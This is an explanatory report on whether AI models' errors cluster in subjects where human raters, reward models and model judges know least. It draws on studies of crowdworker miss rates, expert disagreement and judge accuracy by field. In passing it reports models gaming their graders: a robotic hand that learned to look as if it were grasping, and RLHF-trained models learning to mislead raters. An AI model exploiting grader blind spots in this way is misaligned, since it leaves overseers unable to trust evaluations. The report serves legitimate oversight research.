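# Do model errors concentrate where evaluators have the least expertise?

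## What the question means and how graders shape a model

A large language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learns in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust the model, and much of this work relies on grades. People or programs grade the model's answers, and developers change the model to produce more answers like those that got good grades. Graders know some subjects better than others, and the question is whether the model's errors concentrate in the subjects they know least as a result.

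Suppose an accountant has two answers to grade, one of them about tax. The tax answer comes from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work from a vendor of training data. A client called Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The model correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain. It didn't mention that Anna would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the break if the sale were delayed. An accountant who handles home sales has a fair chance of noticing the omission.

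In an invented example, a model is asked for the pH of hydrochloric acid diluted to 10⁻⁸ moles per litre. It takes the negative logarithm of the concentration, as textbooks teach, and answers 8. That would make the solution alkaline, but diluting an acid with water can't make it alkaline. The calculation leaves out the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, which bring the true value to just under 7. A chemist grading the answer sees the error at once, but an accountant checks the logarithm, finds it correct and accepts the answer.

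### From a verdict to a changed model

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how raters' verdicts shape a model. In this method, known as RLHF, the model writes two or more answers to a prompt and a rater marks the one she prefers. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what raters would prefer and can therefore score answers no person has read. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) adds that when several raters judge the same answer, someone has to combine their verdicts, for example by majority vote, before the reward model learns from them.

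Some training uses no reward model. In mathematics and programming, a checking program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that no such program exists for most real-world tasks. For these, developers turn to a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. A judge that isn't shown a correct answer is called reference-free. Judges often work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) computes the reward by adding the weights of the criteria an answer meets and dividing by the total of the positive weights. If a rubric for Anna's question gave five points for comparing the two dates correctly and three for the deadline, the model's answer would score 5/8 because it meets only the first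 criterion. The word "grader" covers human raters, reward models, model judges and checking programs.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version of the update in which the model writes a batch of answers to one prompt and the grader scores each. The method subtracts the batch average from every score and divides by the spread. This makes answers that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the pH question, six giving 8 and two giving 6.98. If the accountant accepts the six and rejects the two because she cannot see where 6.98 came from, the model moves towards 8. If she accepts all eight, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. The procedure does not check whether the grades are right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey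 of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that the method "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

### Where expertise comes in

Some of the people hired to train models are specialists, while others earn far less and cover a wider range of subjects. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). For the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), Varsha Bansal interviewed raters who work on Google's products through the contractor GlobalLogic, where pay starts at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for "super raters". One super rater had to check answers in astrophysics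 and mathematics although he had, in his words, "no knowledge" of either subject.

Raters of Gemini's answers were once free to skip prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new company guidelines in December 2024 told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. The episode shows raters working outside their fields, but it is unclear whether their ratings were used in training.

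Grading also depends on the expertise of whoever writes the rubric or the reference answer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes training on criteria that experts wrote. With such criteria, a judge who knows no chemistry can grade the pH answer well if a chemist has specified that the calculation must count the ions from water. A mistake by the chemist would then pass into the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, have wrong reference solutions.

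Choosing a judge also involves a trade-off between cost and knowledge. In the set-ups that Plesner and colleagues priced, grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with the small open model Gemma 4 26B.

Coyne argues that developers who want evidence about facts should select raters for expertise in the domain. Common practice is looser. In the InstructGPT work that Coyne reviews, OpenAI screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that one person's reliability varies from one part of a task to another, while RLHF algorithms assume that all evaluations come from the same distribution. These algorithms therefore give the accountant's verdict on the pH answer as much weight as her verdict on Anna's condo.

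A grader's job title guarantees little about her expertise, even in her own field. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study by Mercor, Barton (2026) gave 12 junior accountants simplified accounting tasks. They averaged about 37%, while recent frontier models score at or near 100% on the same tasks. Someone who could not produce an answer may still recognise a bad one, but the result is a reason to judge graders by whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones in a given field, rather than by their profession.

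### Putting a number on a grader

Suppose that the accountant grades 100 tax answers and 100 chemistry answers, and that in each field 60 are right and 40 are wrong.

| Field | Right answers she accepts (of 60) | Wrong answers she accepts (of 40) | True positive rate | False positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 54 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Chemistry | 54 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

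A grader's true positive rate is the share of right answers she accepts, and her false positive rate is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The first rate minus the second is J, or Youden's index, which measures how well she tells right answers from wrong ones. Rad and colleagues explain that a J of 1 means a perfect grader and a J of 0 means verdicts that carry no information. If J is below 0, the grader accepts a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones.

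J is more informative than plain accuracy. The accountant judges 64 of the 100 chemistry answers correctly, but she would have judged 60 correctly by accepting every answer. When a rater chooses between a right answer and a wrong one, the counterpart of J is how much more often she picks the right one than the wrong one.

J doesn't distinguish between rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on a set of mathematics problems in which a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Their J values, about 0.90 and 0.50, don't show that only the judge accepted wrong answers.

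### Not knowing, not having time, not being shown

Graders who know a field can still miss errors in it. Casper and colleagues distinguish mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care, mistakes caused by missing information, and mistakes on tasks that people judge badly even with full information and plenty of time. In their example of missing information, raters judged a robotic hand from a flat image. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it appeared to be grasping the object, and this would have fooled a robotics professor too.

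The causes call for different remedies. Give the accountant another hour with Anna's file and she may well find the deadline. Show her a calculation that the model had left out and she can check it. Neither does much for the pH answer, where the calculation is already on the page and she lacks the one fact that condemns it. (Time and knowledge do trade off somewhat: with an afternoon and a textbook she could learn the fact.)

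This matters when interpreting the experiments, because time and information are easier to vary in a laboratory than knowledge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gave raters three minutes for each reading question. This design can show what people miss when hurried, but it cannot by itself show that they miss more in unfamiliar fields, because the time limit affects their work in every field. In real rating work, these limits occur together. One rater in the Guardian's report had her time per task cut from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of roughly 500 words that she had to read, fact-check and rate.

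### Detection, level and migration

"Errors concentrate where graders are weakest" can mean three things. Detection is the claim that graders miss more errors where they know less. Level is the claim that models make more errors there. Migration is the claim that training on the graders' judgments causes that difference. People easily infer level from detection and then migration from level, but neither inference is safe.

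Graders can miss more errors in a field they know poorly without the model making more errors there. An accountant may know little chemistry, while the model, trained on many chemistry textbooks, is better at chemistry than at tax. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) found a similar mismatch when it compared people with 18 models on short problems. Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, and models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy. The study tested people on solving puzzles, not on grading answers in professional fields. Still, if the ability to grade is even loosely related to the ability to solve, models need not be weak in the fields where graders are.

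Errors can be concentrated where graders are weakest without grading having moved them there. A model may be bad at chemistry before anyone grades it, because the subject is hard or the pre-training data contains little about it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with tests that let some wrong answers pass. Three unrelated models already produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before that training, and on tasks outside the training set the leaky tests made no difference larger than a margin fixed in advance. Worse grading also does not always produce a worse model. Plesner and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 8B, on medical questions. It scored 0.46 with Grok 4.20 as its judge and 0.37 with GPT oss 20B, although GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges. Very weak judges could still do real harm, so grading quality matters, but it does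 not determine the outcome by itself.

Measuring migration therefore requires a comparison with training on correct verdicts. Suppose a model errs on 10% of tax questions and 20% of chemistry questions when trained on correct verdicts, and on 12% and 28% when trained on the accountant's verdicts. The gap between the fields is 16 points under the accountant, but 10 of those would exist under a perfect grader, so migration is the other 6. The chemistry error rate may still have fallen during training, for example from 30% to 28%, when correct verdicts would have brought it down to 20%. Each field's share of all errors can also mislead. If training removes most tax errors and leaves chemistry untouched, chemistry's share rises even though its error rate has not changed.

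The same shift can happen inside a single field. The accountant catches some chemistry errors, such as a slipped decimal or a total that contradicts the working. Training on her verdicts would tend to remove those errors and leave the conceptual ones, so more of the remaining wrong answers would look like the pH answer, which is tidy, confident and arithmetically sound. A comparison of error rates between fields would miss this change, and the rate for chemistry might even fall.

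It would also not show up in any score that relies on the same graders. In the table above, the model is right 60% of the time in both fields, yet the accountant accepts 62 of its tax answers and 84 of its chemistry answers. A developer who trusted her figures would conclude that the model is stronger in chemistry and focus the next round of work on tax. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measured a similar inflation of 8.37 points of reward, which disappeared once the researchers tightened the tests. The paper recommends measuring on tasks the model has not trained on. That would not be enough to correct the accountant's figures, because she would accept the same mistake on new chemistry questions.

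## How much human raters miss outside their own field

The accountant who accepts 30 of 40 wrong chemistry answers is hypothetical. Measuring the same figure for real people requires answers whose errors someone better informed has already found, and raters who don't know which answers those are. Published comparisons don't fully meet these conditions. In some, the researchers serve as the better-informed judges. Others measure how well people answer questions rather than how well they grade, or record only how many errors raters reported. They still give a fair idea of how much raters can miss outside their own field.

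### Crowdworkers against careful annotators

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared crowdworkers' error judgements with their own. They gave five 2023 language models three kinds of everyday task: summarising a news article, writing a product description and answering a how-to question. They used hidden instructions to make some answers authoritative and others cautious, simple or technical. Crowdworkers recruited through Prolific then checked 1,500 answers for several types of error. The researchers checked 300 themselves, more carefully, to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found an error, excluding refusals.

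| Type of error | No style instruction: crowd / authors | Assertive: crowd / authors | Cautious: crowd / authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 4.3 / 20.3 | 2.2 / 24.6 | 7.1 / 12.5 |
| Inconsistent with the request | 5.0 / 15.2 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 8.5 / 14.6 |
| Off topic | 6.3 / 10.2 | 3.9 / 5.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 |
| Repetition | 3.2 / 5.1 | 1.2 / 10.5 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Self-contradiction | 0.2 / 1.7 | 0.3 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 2.1 |
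| Wrong format | 3.2 / 0.0 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 9.0 / 4.2 |

The crowdworkers reported more formatting errors than the authors did, but they missed most of the factual errors. They flagged 4.3% of ordinary answers as factually wrong, while the authors flagged 20.3%. This gap of 16 percentage points grew to 22 when the answers had an assertive tone and shrank to 5 when they had a cautious one.

These flagging rates are not false positive rates, but they set a minimum for them. Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged contained a factual error, they caught at most 4.3 of every 20.3 faulty answers, so they accepted at least 79%. The minimum is 91% for assertive answers and 43% for cautious ones. All three figures are rough because 300 answers across five styles leave about 60 per style, so the authors' 20.3% and 24.6% represent about 12 and 14 faulty answers. The gap between crowdworkers and authors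 is large enough to be credible even with samples this small. The wider gap for assertive answers is less certain, although crowdworkers also reported fewer errors in answers that other raters had found assertive, regardless of the hidden instruction.

Lack of expertise probably explains little of this. The study mostly measures what people miss when they hurry. Checking a recipe for sloe gin, one of the how-to questions, takes no specialist knowledge, and the instructions told raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. But the researchers paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that raters spent less than three minutes on a typical pair.

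In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different prompt as a check on attention. Raters noticed, and scored the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as less factual, although a statement is no less true for appearing under the wrong question. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, report something similar from three rounds of tests with several chatbots. Their evaluators ran correctness, relevance and consistency together, and leaned more on fluency and form as the tasks became denser. (The researchers changed the scoring forms between rounds as well, so density may not be the whole cause.)

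The evidence on tone is mixed. In *But it sounded confident*, a later study of AI medical advice, the accuracy of the advice affected users' trust most, and a confident tone affected it little. Participants often, though not always, spotted inaccurate advice. But they tended to see the chatbot as confident even when the researchers had worded its advice tentatively, so the study hardly tested how people treat an answer that sounds unsure.

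If raters reward assertiveness, training on their ratings should make models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, though this may be partly because good answers come across as assertive. They also found what they call preliminary evidence that training has this effect. At the same rated quality, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers from Command 52B, which Cohere had tuned on preference scores by a different method, but the two models also differ in many other ways. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* later tested directly how such training affects raters' mistakes.

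### Errors that only knowledge reveals

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked people, most of them non-experts, to mark model outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive, or say they were unsure. The tasks were addition, anagrams, science questions, rearranging text such as a conference schedule, and naming the largest city within a given distance of another. Participants typically marked 10% to 40% of wrong answers as correct, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers*. This rate was low enough to make human checking reliable only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Even a hard anagram is easy to check because the rater can compare the letters, whereas checking an answer about cities depends on the rater's own knowledge of geography.

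Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject the answers to those questions more often, even though the models made more errors on them.

For specialist knowledge, the clearest figures come from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that domain experts wrote to be hard to look up. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the results. People who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, with unrestricted web access and more than 30 minutes per question on average. Guessing would give 25%. (The widely used Diamond subset is no evidence of the gap, because its compilers kept only questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.)

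GPQA measures how well people answer questions, not how well they grade answers. But if a grader works out her own answer and accepts the model's only when the two match, and the model's wrong answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, an expert would accept 65% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.53. A non-expert would accept 34% and 22%, for a J of 0.12. The non-expert's low false positive rate doesn't show skill, because she rejects most answers, right or wrong. Few raters would work this way in practice. A model's answer usually comes with an explanation, and a non-expert will probably trust it over her own guess. She would then accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

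Laypeople seem to miss most inaccurate medical answers. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer 150 questions that patients had posted on the telemedicine site HealthTap. Four physicians rated the accuracy of each answer. In one experiment, 96 laypeople each judged ten answers without knowing their source. The answers came from a pool of 30 AI answers that the physicians had rated high in accuracy, 30 that they had rated low, and 30 answers by doctors. The laypeople called 95% of the high-accuracy answers valid and 87% of the low-accuracy ones. If the low-accuracy answers count as wrong, J, the difference between these two rates, is about 0.08.

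The doctors' own answers did worst, at 81%. Participants also found them harder to understand, which suggests they were judging clarity more than medical content. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws a similar distinction between novices, who may focus on the tone or length of medical advice, and clinicians, who check whether it gets the urgency right and whether its confidence fits the evidence.

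The 87% probably overstates how many bad answers got through. An answer with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" counted as low-accuracy, so some of these answers were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also seem to have known they were grading an AI. When three of them rated the doctors' answers too, they rated the AI's significantly less accurate, whereas six other physicians who did not know the sources rated the two about equally. Knowing the source may have led the physicians to put some acceptable answers in the low-accuracy group.

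In a 2023 analysis cited by Hosking and colleagues, Kabir and colleagues found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to coding questions. People still preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39% of the time, apparently because of its wordy, chatty style. We cannot calculate a false positive rate from these figures because they do not show how often the preferred answer was wrong.

| Material | Raters | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Basis |
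|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks, no style instruction | Crowdworkers | at least 79% | – | Floor calculated from flagging rates in Hosking and colleagues |
| Everyday tasks, assertive answers | Crowdworkers | at least 91% | – | Same |
| Everyday tasks, cautious answers | Crowdworkers | at least 43% | – | Same |
| Five tasks, from sums to science | Mostly non-experts | typically 10–40% | – | Engadget on Zhou and colleagues |
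| Medical advice | Laypeople | 87% | 95% | Shekar and colleagues; "wrong" includes doubtful answers |
| Graduate-level science | Skilled non-experts | 22% | 34% | Calculated from GPQA accuracy, if graders accept only matching answers |
| Graduate-level science | Experts | 12% | 65% | Same |

The rows differ in what counts as a wrong answer, so the table can't show that laypeople are worse at judging medicine than science. Only the GPQA rows compare experts and non-experts on the same questions. The study by Zhou and colleagues is closest to the accountant's situation because it reports how non-experts did on several kinds of material.

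Raters who know that they lack the expertise to judge something could in principle say so, and developers could give their ratings less weight. Google's instruction that Gemini's raters should judge the parts they understand depends on raters knowing which parts those are. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do. In the study, 48 experts and 174 juniors rated short pitches for research projects. On a five-point scale, the juniors reported less familiarity with the subject than the experts (2.81 against 3.15) but almost the same confidence in their ratings (3.46 against 3.50). This is weak evidence, because the difference in familiarity is small.

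### When experts disagree

All these comparisons treat the better-informed party as right. In some fields experts don't agree well enough for that.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to mental health messages written by the researchers. The psychiatrists shared a calibrated rubric of eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers), ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a common minimum of 0.40. They agreed least on suicide and self-harm and most on attention-deficit disorder, where clinical guidelines are less prescriptive.

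Some psychiatrists were consistently stricter than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, whereas carelessness would have scattered the scores at random. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave weight to the person's culture. Without either misreading a reply, one rater could score it well for keeping a suicidal user talking while another scored it badly for not directing the user to emergency help.

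In such a case the false positive rate depends on whose verdict counts as the truth. A reward model trained on the average rating would learn a compromise that none of the three psychiatrists holds. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* argues that expertise becomes most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures, but here the psychiatrists disagreed despite sharing a rubric. Three raters are too few to establish how common such disagreement is, but psychiatrists have a history of it. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

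Elsewhere, shared expertise seems to make raters more alike. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, reanalysed 3,850 evaluations of engineers' designs for an arm for Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot. Evaluators had scored each design from 1 to 7 for feasibility, novelty and overall quality. Kitch and Shah estimated how much of the variance in overall quality scores the feasibility and novelty scores could not explain. It was 0.41 among evaluators with expertise in both robotics and aerospace, 0.65 among those with expertise in one, and 0.85 among those with neither. Evaluators with both were thus the most predictable, but the differences among the remaining groups were not statistically significant. Those with both also supplied only 89 evaluations, which is few given the 49 possible combinations of feasibility and novelty scores.

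Two double experts could disagree completely about whether a design was feasible and still count as consistent, as long as they combined their feasibility and novelty scores in the same way. Consistent raters may also be wrong, since the analysis did not compare their scores with how well the designs worked. Consistency still matters for training because a reward model can learn a consistent standard from fewer examples.

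Raters can disagree because they lack knowledge or because they apply different standards, and the remedies differ. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish four possible sources of a rating: no opinion, an opinion made up on the spot, a distortion in how the question measures opinion, and a genuine preference. Researchers can detect missing opinions by asking the same question again later, and improvised ones by rewording it. Both checks miss some distortions. For example, if one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently, so researchers have to ask what they meant or compare patterns across groups. In their analysis of a set of harm ratings, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict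 for 18.6% of prompts.

Raters who don't know a relevant fact can still be consistent. The accountant would accept a pH of 8 whenever she was asked and however the question was worded, until someone told her about the ions from water. A rough test, for both factual questions and matters of judgment, is to give raters the fact or argument they lacked and ask them again. If their verdicts converge, they disagreed out of ignorance. If they understand each other's reasons but keep their scores, they hold different standards, as the psychiatrists appear to.

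A developer can fix a rater's ignorance by finding a better-qualified rater, but if raters have different standards, the developer has to choose one standard or train on several. A disagreement can involve both knowledge and standards, since a clinician may be strict about self-harm partly because she has seen outcomes that her colleagues have not.

### Whether help closes the gap

The non-experts who tried GPQA had plenty of time and a search engine, and they scored nine percentage points above chance. Searching works best for people who know what to search for, and nothing in the pH answer would prompt the accountant to look anything up.

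An assistant that can explain the subject helps raters more. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question a chatbot before answering multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Many need specialised knowledge, so this set tests whether the chatbot helps people who lack it. To test whether the chatbot also helps people who lack time, the study used QuALITY, which has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and gave participants five minutes, too little to read one.

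| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Long stories in five minutes (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

Using the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap to experts on MMLU and slightly more on QuALITY, although the expert score for MMLU is a guess at how a committee of specialists would do. Each task had only four participants and 100 questions per condition, and the researchers had dropped a fifth participant from each task for doing too well unaided. Some of the gain came from how participants questioned the chatbot. They learned to ask for definitions before asking for an answer, and to present each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies.

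On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. The participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 questions, and it was wrong on about 16 of those. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that simple AI explanations tended to make people trust the AI too much and so made the human and the AI less accurate together. Warnings are a weak remedy, since disclaimers in *But it sounded confident* had mixed effects on whether users would seek a second opinion.

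*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* notes that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA's Diamond subset when the set came out, and that later models do much better. A non-expert who copied a strong assistant's answers would beat one who worked alone, but she would also copy its mistakes. A grader's job is to catch those mistakes, and her overall accuracy would not show whether she had caught any.

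*EduPanel* (2026) uses a design that could measure how much raters miss outside their own field. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan rated teaching videos unaided, then again with an AI judge's scores and reasons visible. The researchers had replaced some of those scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors. They left out cases where spotting the error required knowledge from outside the video, so the study tests whether people stay alert when an AI advises them. Testing assistance outside a rater's own field would require planting the kind of errors that *EduPanel* excluded.

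## How much model judges miss on questions they cannot answer

When a model judge grades alone, with no human rater to assist, the errors it can catch depend on what it knows.

A reference-free judge can grade an answer by solving the question and comparing results, or by how plausible the answer looks. On the pH question, a judge that counts the ions from water will get just under 7 and reject the answer 8. A judge that leaves them out will get 8, accept every answer with the same mistake and reject the right one, so its J on that question is −1. Checking an answer to the pH question is no easier than solving it, unlike factoring a large number, where finding the prime factors is hard but multiplying proposed factors together is easy.

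Judging an answer by how plausible it sounds is a poor substitute for knowing whether it is correct. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) used a model to rewrite answers so that one surface feature, such as length, changed while the rest stayed as similar as possible. Reward models and model judges disagreed with the majority of human raters about which version was better in 39.4% of comparisons. Style influences human raters too, so this figure doesn't measure how often the models were wrong.

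### Finance questions, split by whether the judge could answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model grades worse on questions it can't answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark, MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for those 40, and the researchers corrected the 15 that were wrong or badly reasoned before using them.

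Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and the finance professionals graded the responses to their own questions. Graders marked a response wrong if it contained a single error. The study left out the 14% of cases in which the graders reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then served as judges. In one test, a judge had to pick the right response from a pair in which the other was wrong. It was given no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or an expert's answer. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the researchers could compare its verdicts on questions it had answered correctly with those on questions it had answered incorrectly.

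They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Guessing between two responses gives 50% agreement, so a kappa of 0.86 corresponds to agreement on about 93% of pairs, and 0.16 to about 58%. Kappa here is the pairwise counterpart of J, since 93% right picks minus 7% wrong ones gives 0.86. (The conversion ignores ties, which the study recorded when a judge changed its pick after the two responses swapped places.)

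| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: expert's | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
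| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o judged with its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it could not. Every judge did worse on questions it could not answer, whether or not it was given its own answer. Phi-4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong.

The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder in general, so difficulty could explain some of the drop. But giving GPT-4o an expert's answer raised it from 0.16 to 0.83 on the same questions, which suggests that it mostly lacked the answer. Even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better with expert answers than GPT-4o did without them.

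A model's answer that people have checked may be nearly as good a reference as one an expert writes, but a wrong reference can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges averaged a kappa of 0.69 when given the experts' references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified. They averaged 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had altered to make them wrong.

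Judges also accepted a larger share of wrong responses when they had written those responses themselves. Krumdick and colleagues treat this as self-preference. It could also happen because the same gap in knowledge causes both the wrong answer and the wrong verdict.

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 68% of the finance questions right. Current models would probably miss fewer, so the drop would affect fewer questions. We can't tell from the study whether newer judges grade any better on the questions they still miss.

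### Error rates by field

Programs that check answers by fixed rules need no knowledge of a field, but they can still do much worse in one field than in another. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three widely used programs. In mathematics, the programs accepted 86% of right answers on average, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were right. On general-science questions, the three accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of right answers.

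The programs are less reliable when a right answer can take many forms. A program may treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as different answers, and these variations are more common in science than in school mathematics. Almost everything the programs accepted in science was right, so their J falls there because they reject right answers. A model trained on their verdicts would lose credit for some right answers but would seldom get credit for wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were right.

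Model judges can recognise different wordings of an answer, but they are weak in some fields. For *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) collected about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in four sciences. One model answered the questions, and people trained in the subjects graded its answers. The researchers then compared those grades with the verdicts of several model judges, some general-purpose and some trained specifically to check answers. All the judges saw a reference answer.

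| Judges | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 78–81% | 87–95% | 86–90% | 55–69% |
| Four trained checkers | 80–83% | 92–94% | 95–96% | 87–90% |

The table shows the share of verdicts that were correct. General models did worst in biology. If 45% of the biology answers were right, as in the benchmark as a whole, they accepted between 43% and 69% of the wrong ones. The trained checkers did worst in mathematics, where they recognised only 54% to 65% of the right answers. The hardest field to grade therefore differed between the two kinds of judge, so a developer who switches from one kind to the other may get a judge that is weak in a different field.

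These models were small, and the test limited their output to a few characters, so they had no room to reason. They also had the reference answer, so the biology result doesn't show that they knew little biology. Biology answers are often descriptions, and deciding whether two descriptions mean the same thing is harder than comparing two numbers.

Gupta and Joshi cite two tests of judges that work from a rubric. The first compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. In medicine, the weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of met ones. In science, it credited 19.8% of unmet criteria and rejected 4.4% of met ones. If the panel was right, the weak judge's J was about 0.83 in medicine and 0.76 in science. The second tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric criteria. The results correspond to a J of 0.11 for the worst judge and 0.70 for the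 best.

### Stronger models make errors that judges miss

A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's answers without a reference answer. Each model tried each problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across models, and a model's ability by its own success rate.

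Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers that judges rejected in this study fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger. A stronger model's wrong answers may come with more coherent reasoning, which would give the judge less to object to. This seems more likely than the explanation that strong models fail on harder problems, where errors are harder to see, because the share of errors that judges caught had no clear relationship with difficulty.

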